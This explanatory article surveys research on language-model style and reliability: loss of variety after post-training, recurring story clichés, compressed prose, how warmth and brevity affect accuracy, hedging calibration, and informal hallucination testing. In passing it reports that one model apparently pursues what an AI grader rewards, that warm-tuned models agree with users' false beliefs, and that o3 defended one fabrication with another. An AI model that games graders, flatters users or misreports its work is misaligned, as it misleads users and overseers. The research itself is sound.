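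All 20 models in NoveltyBench had been through post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of its stages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared the stages using Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each one. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems, and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

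Each stage cut variety by about half. This counts against typicality bias as a complete explanation, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't use preference ratings and came before the stage that does. Results from other research differ on how much fine-tuning matters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could end up with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. Preference training reduces variety more consistently than supervised fine-tuning does.

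### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

Mentions of goblins spread partly because OpenAI trained a model on text that its earlier models had written. Many developers train on text from models, including other companies' models, which may explain why competing products share some habits.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

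The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for Elias there. The 11 words were rare in the pre-training text. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (under 4%) contained any of them, but that share grew with each stage, from 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

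A model that copied the proportions in its data would write about lighthouses only occasionally, so something in training must have made them more common. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. The sharpening described by Zhang, Yu and colleagues could also contribute, but nobody has tested either idea by retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories.

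How the other three companies' models picked up Elias is also unclear, because their training data are private. Hamilton and Mimno think the companies probably used some of the same preference data. The evidence for inheritance is therefore strong within OpenAI's models, where the company found the goblins in its own data, but only circumstantial between companies. GPT-6.2 Astra gave two testers the invented name "Bellwether", which looks like a habit of the same kind, but no one has traced its origin.

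### Why the prose became compressed

None of this accounts for the main complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, that its explanations are too compressed to follow. If anything, graders that reward length and formatting should have made its explanations too wordy.

One possible cause is pressure to use fewer tokens. Users pay by the token, so a model that solves a problem in fewer tokens is cheaper to run. OpenAI has advertised shorter output since at least December 2025, when it described GPT-5.2 as generally less verbose than its predecessors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results on several tests with substantially fewer output tokens, and warns that messages between its agents may contain grammar or spacing errors. If training rewards a correct result and penalizes length, a model can easily improve its score by dropping articles, connecting words and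 background, as long as the result stays correct.

Automatic graders are another possible cause. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. A grader given the task, the right answer and perhaps the model's working can follow a terse report that would baffle someone returning from a break. Training against such a grader would not reward the model for explaining itself.

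Both explanations are conjecture. OpenAI's guides do not describe the rewards it used, and Mowshowitz gives only his impression of the finished model. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo rated longer, decorated answers higher, so a similar grader alone might have made Astra wordier. The grader explanation therefore also requires a penalty for length, an instruction to be brief or a very different kind of grader.

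OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, confirms one part of what users noticed. It warns that working shorthand, whether the model's own or another agent's, can slip into the model's final answer after a long task. For example, a report may use an abbreviation that the model coined hours earlier as if the reader already knew it. This explains some of the compressed prose, but not why the model's working notes became so terse.

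### Tone as a setting

Some changes of tone are intentional. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, low suits short answers and simple database queries, while medium and high produce longer, more structured code with explanations. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers that low was often the better starting point for concise responses, but that customer-facing products might need explicit instructions about personality and warmth.

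Developers who build on these models then write system prompts to correct whatever the current model does too much, but the next model may behave differently. OpenAI said in its guide to GPT-6 that GPT-6 Astra tended towards detailed, formatted responses and might repeat phrases across sessions, so a developer could reasonably have told it to be concise. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more concise by default, and OpenAI advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they switch. A developer who kept the old instruction would be asking an already concise model to cut further. Some complaints about a new model's tone may therefore be caused by old prompts, although the testers who disliked Astra's prose were not all using it through such applications.

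The two guides also suggest prompts that target known faults. For GPT-6, OpenAI recommends banning "delve", "it's worth noting", "genuinely" and sentences of the form "This isn't about X. It's about Y." It also warns against invented compound labels such as "exact-head checks". For GPT-6.2, it suggests telling the model to treat the final answer as the user's first look at the work and to leave out any shorthand from its reasoning. OpenAI gives no figures on how well these prompts work.

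### What has been tried

Telling a model to drop a habit works only for some models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers now associate with AI. When told to avoid them, GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 5.41, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 was down to 0.29, so a developer can apparently remove a habit between generations even if it resisted instructions before. The study attributes the differences to post-training, because models that learned from similar text behaved differently. That is reasonable, but companies differ in many other ways, and the study did not isolate any one of them.

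Removing a bias from the graders is hard. A preference for lists is harder to filter out than the few words the goblin filter targeted, because it runs through a whole dataset. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that discarding biased comparisons removed much of the training data and produced a weaker model. They also tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to correct several biases. Its preference for bold type had fallen from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5% to 84%.

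A vague request for originality has little effect. In NoveltyBench, neither a system prompt asking for unique answers nor rewording the request increased variety much. Leaving the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked much better, and made three leading models' answers about as varied as the human writers'.

Raising the temperature, which makes less probable answers more likely, can also fail. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of replies named the same one. For some prompts, the odds in favour of the top option were over a million to one, and doubling the temperature would still leave them at about 1,100 to one. Developers can't try this with GPT-6.2, which does not accept a temperature setting.

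Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a method called Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but gives a typical spread of jokes when asked for a spread. The table shows their average variety scores out of 100.

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several, with probabilities |
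|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Their main result is that the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request does. Most of that increase comes from asking for several answers, and asking for their probabilities adds less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no reliable benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the valid answers if asked plainly for all of them and 87.2% if asked for answers with probabilities. Asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage by about one percentage point.

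The method raised the score of the Tülu 3 model from 10.8% after DPO to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's. Most of the variety had therefore survived post-training, but ordinary requests no longer brought it out.

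## Does the tone of an answer say anything about its accuracy?

The tone of an answer is weak evidence of whether it is true, and readers rely on it more than they should. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether changing a model's tone changes its accuracy, whether a model's hedges match its chance of being right, and whether readers mistake style for reliability. The evidence on each is also relevant to the broader claim that false statements and repetitive output are forms of the same fault.

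### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier model makes more mistakes. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and all five became less accurate.

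| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm versions' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) repeats that range. But the average rise on the ordinary questions was below 10 points in all four tests, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models or from harder versions of the questions.

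In the harder versions, the researchers added a personal remark, a false belief or both. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think so. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

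Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies were slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge barely changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. A developer who looked only at those tests would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

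The most important check was to fine-tune the three largest models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on these conversations did not by itself make large models much less accurate. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning for it.

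### Is warmth to blame?

Ibrahim and colleagues did not train any model on the original, unrewritten replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

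| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones. The researchers blame a mismatch between the training data, which are long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

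Both studies may be right. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any such training, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold check only on large ones. The original replies also came from an older version of ChatGPT, so the models may have learned its mistakes from them. A newer model could have corrected some of those mistakes while rewriting the replies. Settling the question would require training large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies.

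Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also built a smaller training set from the same kinds of task as their tests. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on warm answers from this set, its scores on the three factual tests did not change. A model can therefore become warmer without becoming less accurate on factual questions, at least when its training examples resemble the tests.

Their results on honesty are less reassuring. They compared uniformly warm training with adaptive training, in which the tone was direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was wrong and warm for emotional support. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere, the uniformly warm model scored lower in all six comparisons. The adaptive examples may have taught more than tone, because some of them modelled disagreement with a mistaken user. Even so, the pattern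 suggests that indiscriminate warmth harms a model's tendency to contradict people more than its recall of facts.

Prompts produced a similar contrast. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%, but a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages gave the highest TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested. The always-warm prompt had inconsistent effects on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised the model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because such a detailed prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning, but halved its medical reasoning score.

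### Asking for short answers

An instruction to be brief can also make a model less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on reliable sources, satire and misleading forum posts. The system prompts were either neutral or asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". When asked to be brief, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

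One question in the study was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins an election. The story is false, but a model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement. A good answer has to reject the premise and explain why, which takes more words than naming a country. This is a plausible reason for the effect, though the study did not test it separately.

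The user's tone also affected accuracy. When people introduced a false claim with "I firmly believe that" instead of "Could it be true that", 10 of the 17 models were significantly worse at refuting it, by up to 15%.

Later work suggests that asking for brevity often removes detail more than it introduces errors. *BenchOverflow* (2026) found that a reminder to be concise reduced the share of fully correct answers, but several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly moved from complete answers to partial ones. Models also differ widely in how closely they follow such instructions. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. Some models in *Phare* may therefore have stayed accurate only because they did not follow the instruction.

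This evidence doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra's compressed style makes it less accurate, because *Phare* tested earlier models whose brevity came from a prompt rather than training. But it is a good reason to check a terse model on questions with false premises.

### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure whether a model hedges in the right places. For each claim in an answer, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. The score for the whole answer is:

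faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes that Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911. In 20 more tries, it always names Amundsen but gives 1911 only 12 times, so its confidence is 1 in the name and 0.6 in the year. If it states both plainly, it expresses a confidence of 1 in each, and the score is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2, or 0.8. If it writes "probably in 1911" and readers take "probably" to mean 70%, the score rises to 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2, or 0.95.

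To compare models, the researchers average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally, which gives a model that states everything plainly a score of 0.5. In 2024, GPT and Gemini models with no special instructions scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. Asking them to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

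*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set. The researchers then had a model write more elaborate prompts, which told other models to reflect on their confidence and express any doubt in their answers. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple prompt 83% of the time.

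A high score does not mean that an answer is right, since a model that repeats the same misconception in all 20 tries and states it plainly gets a perfect score of 1. Conversely, two methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy made the hedging much worse, and one of them lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on questions about obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.21. This is consistent with the finding that the internal activity tracking a model's accuracy has almost nothing in common with the activity behind the confidence percentage it states.

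Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of models' answers with their accuracy in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked for expressions of certainty. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and an expected 25% for guessing. Confident wording was therefore some indication of accuracy, but almost half of the confident answers were still wrong.

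### What readers make of style

People pay attention to hedges. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 participants about obscure capital cities and showed them how an AI agent began its reply. Participants chose to rely on the agent about 90% of the time when it sounded certain or made a plain statement, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it hedged. Kim and colleagues counted unhedged sentences as confident, which matches how these participants behaved.

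In another version, participants played 50 rounds and got feedback on each choice. Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds, and its tone matched its accuracy after that. Participants made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds. When Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers early on, they made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. False confidence therefore seems to harm later choices more than needless doubt does, though the exact numbers are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people.

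Length can also make people trust an answer more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. When given the models' usual explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

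The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones did. But people were no better at spotting errors with a long explanation (0.54) than with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57).

When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether its answers were correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could recognise a doubtful answer, but most didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A hedge that reflects the model's confidence is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up.

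An agreeable tone can also change how people judge their own behavior. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in 2026. Validating advice made people more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it.

### One fault or several?

False statements and odd tone might seem to be one problem if warmth, brevity and hedging can all affect accuracy or trust. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues made the related argument that hallucination, sameness of output and several other failures are all forms of miscalibration, which they divide into four types.

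| Type | What should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The model's choices and the odds it was told to follow | Choosing 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim and how often such claims are right | Confidently miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of answers and the range of valid ones | Giving everyone the same kind of book recommendation |
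| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability and its actual success | Spending about 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

In this scheme, hallucination is mainly semantic miscalibration, and repetitive stories are distributional miscalibration. Sycophancy is also semantic, because the model is too confident that the user is right. The types can overlap. An agent that misjudges its own ability early in a task can carry the mistake through every later step.

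Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal" and do not claim that one remedy would fix all four types. A researcher using the framework asks what distribution a model produces and what it should produce.

Hu and colleagues themselves make a good case for treating the faults as separate. Models may favour the number 7 because people do, invent facts because they lack knowledge, and repeat themselves because preference training rewards a single best answer. The faults also need different remedies. A web search can supply a missing fact, while a higher temperature can sometimes add variety.

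Hu and colleagues reply that such remedies are patches, because searching doesn't teach a model which facts it already knew and raising the temperature doesn't teach it which questions have only one right answer. They conclude that all four types reflect an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that lasting progress requires fixing this "root". This conclusion goes further than their own caveat allows. Their examples show that each patch leaves some miscalibration, but not that the remaining defect is the same each time.

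The word "miscalibration" also covers different kinds of target. The historical record settles whether Amundsen reached the South Pole in 1911, but someone has to decide how varied a set of stories should be. The word also fits some oddities of tone poorly, since a report full of unexplained abbreviations is hard to read even if the model's confidence and variety are both perfect.

### What would show a common cause

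Factual errors and odd tone clearly have some different causes. A base model can get an obscure birthday wrong before anyone has trained it to be an assistant, while OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward for one personality. A shared cause is more plausible for overconfidence and sameness, because both tend to increase during post-training.

Raters' preference for familiar text could produce both. Suppose a base model gives one date a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each is right that often. Raters who can't tell which date is correct may favour the first because it is more familiar. With the same values that raised a joke's probability from 60% to 92%, preference training would make the model give the first date 92% of the time, although that date would still be right only 60% of the time. This would explain the excess confidence, but not why the base model was unsure of the date.

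A dislike of hedging is another candidate, because it would affect both tone and apparent confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that an openly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human ratings used to train it, where hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones.

If the models with the most repetitive prose also made the most confident errors, that would be weak evidence for either idea, because the models may also differ in size, data and much else. Training copies of one model that differ only in the suspected cause, such as the raters' bias towards familiar text, would give stronger evidence. If removing the bias restored both variety and calibration, the two faults would share at least that cause. If it restored only one, they would be at least partly separate.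 The experiment would also need a copy with neutral training to measure the effect of the training itself, as the dispute over warmth shows.

Researchers could also look inside the models for a mechanism shared by tone and accuracy. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried this for warmth and compliance with harmful requests, measuring how closely their patterns of internal activity aligned. Before fine-tuning, the alignment was high in Llama 3.1 8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models, so a link found in one model family may not hold in another.

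## How do people catch errors by using a model, and how far can that be trusted?

Most people judge a new model by asking it questions and noticing when an answer looks wrong, not by running experiments like those on warmth and brevity. One bad reply can prove that a model has a fault, but a few replies are weak evidence of how common the fault is or whether another model would do better.

### Seven informal tests

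The simplest test is to ask about a subject the tester knows better than almost anyone, such as their own street or business, and check every claim in the reply. This exposes invented details that a stranger would accept. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, Willison recounts how Adrian Holovaty, who runs the sheet-music service SoundSlice, found an invented detail by accident. People kept uploading guitar tablature typed as plain text, which SoundSlice's scanner could not read, because ChatGPT had told them it could. Holovaty knew the feature did not exist, but his company then built it because that was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

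Another test is to ask for more detail after a right answer. Once a model has named Amundsen as the first to reach the South Pole, the tester can ask who his four companions were, then what each of them did before the expedition. Each question asks about facts that appear less often in training text, where a model is more likely to guess. The test shows when the answers start to include invented details, and whether an "I don't know" comes first. The tester needs a reliable source to check the later answers, because invented details will sound as convincing as correct ones.

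A tester can also make up a book and its author, search the web to confirm that neither exists, and ask for a summary. If the model supplies a plot, it has hallucinated, as the model in *HalluLens* did when it described a nonexistent bookshop. The test also needs some real but obscure books, because otherwise a model that denies knowing any unfamiliar title would get a perfect score.

Questions with false premises expose a model's tendency to go along with the user. For example, someone might ask how Captain Scott celebrated when he got home from the South Pole. Scott died on the return journey, so the model should correct the question rather than describe a celebration. The same test works with documents. Willison made a PDF with one white page and one black page and asked GPT-4.1 mini to describe the images. It described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a sitting cat. The full-size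 GPT-4.1 correctly reported that both pages were blank.

In programming, the false premise can be an impossible request. In arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer asked two models for Python code with contradictory requirements, comparing the task to delivering packages to three houses at once without stopping the truck. DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for almost four minutes, then wrote the code as though nothing were wrong. GLM-5.2 took 12 seconds to warn that a literal reading of the request would be unsound. The post cites this as evidence that very large models fail to learn when to say "I don't know". One request to two models can't support such a broad claim, and the developer used a temperature of 1, so either model might respond differently next time. But a footnote lists the temperature, reasoning setting, system prompt and hosting companies, so other people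 can repeat the test.

Repeating a question exposes arbitrary errors, such as the three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai. Each attempt needs a fresh conversation with any memory feature off, so the model can't copy its previous answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used repetition on everyday questions. Three attempts are often too few. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, three attempts will all be right 51% of the time, and even ten will all be right 11% of the time. Answers can also agree because the model repeats the same misconception each time.

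When an answer cites sources, the tester can open each one and check that it exists, that it supports the claim, and that any quotation appears in it word for word. In May 2026, The New York Times corrected an article that had presented an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Willison points out that checking references can't reveal what an answer leaves out, since the tool's searches may never have found it. To check for that, the tester has to search separately for the missing side of the story.

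Finally, a tester can expose false reports of work by asking an agent which files it opened, which programs it ran and what went wrong, then comparing its answers with the log. The log is essential because a model may defend one fabrication with another, as Transluce found with o3.

### A benchmark about one man

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, used his knowledge of his own life to benchmark language models. He sent each model the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and collected one reply per model between April 2025 and February 2026. He used the developers' programming interfaces instead of chat apps and set the temperature to 0 where he could, to make replies as repeatable as possible. He then read each reply himself, counted the false statements and made notes on the style.

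His results list 33 models, of which 13 made no errors. These are some of the others, along with their relatives.

| Model | Date of query | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | August 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 4 |
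| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 10 or more |

Most of the errors were plausible. Monperrus finished his doctorate in 2008, but various models gave the year as 2007 or 2009. Grok 3 changed the name of his program Astor to "AstOrGen". Five models linked him to research groups with convincing acronyms, including STAMP, SOFT and SWIT. Grok 4 listed honours he had never received and an interest in photography, which he says he doesn't have. One would expect these errors from models that have learned the general form of an academic biography but not the details of his.

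The style varied just as much. The open model gpt-oss-20b used 68 bullet points and Gemini 3 Pro used 40, while GPT-5 mini and several others wrote essays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided his life into sections with headings like "Teaching and Mentorship". Many models wrote in the first person, with phrases like "I don't have", which Monperrus considers less suitable for an encyclopedia-style biography. He approved of GPT-5's pointers to more current information.

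The great strength of this test is that Monperrus had first-hand knowledge of the answers. He didn't need Wikipedia to know that his doctorate was in model-driven software engineering, not genetic algorithms. But the ranking of the models is much less reliable than the marking, because he counted errors without dividing by the number of claims, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most. Qwen3-235B gave no biography and replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus agreed that he wasn't famous, but called the lack of any biography a different kind of failure.

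Each model gave only one reply, so the differences between the error counts of 0, 2 and 0 for GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 may be due to chance. As a published researcher, Monperrus has left far more traces online than most people, which weakens his argument that he is representative of average people because he is not widely known. His paper also prints the correct answers, so future models may learn them from it. Marking by hand can also introduce mistakes, and the paper gives GPT-4 eight errors in one place and seven in another.

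Monperrus also tested whether models could identify the false statements for him. He gave five models the biographies and a list of all the false statements he had found, and asked which ones appeared in each text. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 88% of the matches it should have found, and about 99% of the matches it reported were correct. GPT-4o mini found only 34%, and three quarters of the matches it reported were wrong. The models were only matching text against his list, so catching false statements that aren't on it still takes someone who knows the subject.

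### What a few questions can establish

Suppose a model answers 30 questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰

A model with a 5% error rate would answer all 30 questions correctly 21% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate would do so 4% of the time. The usual convention rules out only error rates that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could be nearly 10%.

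The rule of three puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/n after n answers with no errors. A model with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of giving n correct answers in a row. When p is small, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Thirty error-free answers are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

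A few errors are even harder to interpret. Two wrong answers in ten suggest an error rate of 20%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 56%. A model at the bottom of that range would make two or more errors in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model at the top would make two or fewer equally rarely. A tester who finds two errors in ten therefore can't tell whether the model is rarely wrong or wrong more than half the time.

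These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. A model that wrongly names Bordeaux as the place where Monperrus studied will probably name the wrong supervisor too, so ten questions about his doctorate provide less information about the model's overall error rate than ten on different subjects. Asking one question ten times measures the model's reliability on that question only. The same caution applies to the 13 biographies with no errors. Monperrus concluded that "zero-hallucination is achievable", which is true of a single reply. But even if a reply contained 20 independent claims, all correct, the error rate on similar claims could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three.

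### Why more reports don't always help

Thousands of people try each new model, but the reports that reach the public are a poor sample of what the model wrote, so the number of people testing it doesn't solve the problem of small samples.

People post the failures that are funny or alarming. If a million people each ask a model ten questions, a model with a 1% error rate gives 100,000 wrong answers, and one with a 0.1% error rate gives 10,000. Either model would fill social media with screenshots for weeks, so people can't judge from the number of screenshots which of the two they are using.

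Testers also ask unusual questions. They like hard puzzles and questions about themselves, while most people ask practical questions, such as whether they can freeze cooked rice. Many testers also save the questions that the last model got wrong. This makes the next model look better than it is, because some of those failures were bad luck and the old model might also have answered correctly on a second attempt.

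Two people who think they are testing the same model may be using different models, or the same model with different settings. One person's model may look up a birthday through web search while the other's has to recall it. Their reasoning settings and their apps' hidden system prompts may also differ. *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ChatGPT's free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and had no access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. A free user's complaint about "ChatGPT" is therefore not evidence about the model that subscribers use, even if Luna was better than the previous free model, as OpenAI countered.

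The product can also change between tests. A company can alter an app's system prompt, tools or default reasoning time without changing the model's weights, and it doesn't always announce this. The user's work changes too. In a forum thread from June 2026, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, someone complained that the model now ignored instructions and lost track of context. Other users reasonably asked which of the several GPT-5 models this was, and whether the documentation in the person's project had recently grown, which would give any model more to lose track of.

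Reviewers also read each other's posts. After a well-known tester calls a model lazy, other people start noticing laziness and using the same word. Fifty posts that follow such a verdict may contain much less information than five by people who hadn't seen it.

### Did GPT-6 Astra get worse?

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that everyone praised the model at first, but by 15 September many posts were complaints that it had lost much of its intelligence. Chinese-language users seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. The article suggests that OpenAI was short of computing power or had limited the model on purpose, but it doesn't establish either.

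OpenAI released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex software that day, and some users said it helped, though not completely. Their reports are no better evidence than the original complaints, because people who have just installed a fix expect an improvement.

Some users tried to be more rigorous. They asked the model for the date its knowledge ended, or had it draw a bird riding a bicycle, which is a popular informal test. Others used a web page that sets three random challenges and analyses the replies. Models are bad at being random, so each has recognisable habits when it picks "random" numbers. The test could therefore reveal that a different model was answering. But a change in the system prompt or settings might also change the numbers, and the same model could give worse answers without any change in the numbers it tends to pick.

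Another explanation for the complaints is that they and the early praise may have come partly from different people with different work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that the model was going first to a limited set of organisations and only over the following days to paying ChatGPT users.

Astra may also have seemed to be doing less work because it had done less than other models from the start. On a test of office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 9 September that Astra took 24 turns per task, even at its maximum effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. It also scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, so Sol's work should win about 56% of comparisons between them. But on another business test, Astra beat Sol by 69% to 60%. Someone who switched from Sol to Astra could have taken a week to notice that Astra did less work, and then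 concluded that the model had changed.

Such complaints should be taken seriously because some earlier ones were justified. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published an account of quality problems in its coding tool, Claude Code, and that in May the head of OpenAI's Codex acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. But complaints continued after both companies' fixes, so users could not reliably tell from their impressions when the problem was over.

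People can be just as convinced that a model has secretly improved. Digital Today reported that in June 2026, some subscribers who selected GPT-5.5 Pro thought they were getting a different model because its web designs and games looked better and jobs that used to take about ten minutes could take more than an hour. They suspected a private test of GPT-5.6, but as with Astra, they had inferred which model was running from how it behaved. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user who complained about GPT-5.6 Sol in September was more careful, describing a sudden fall in quality but adding that they could not verify OpenAI's internal routing.

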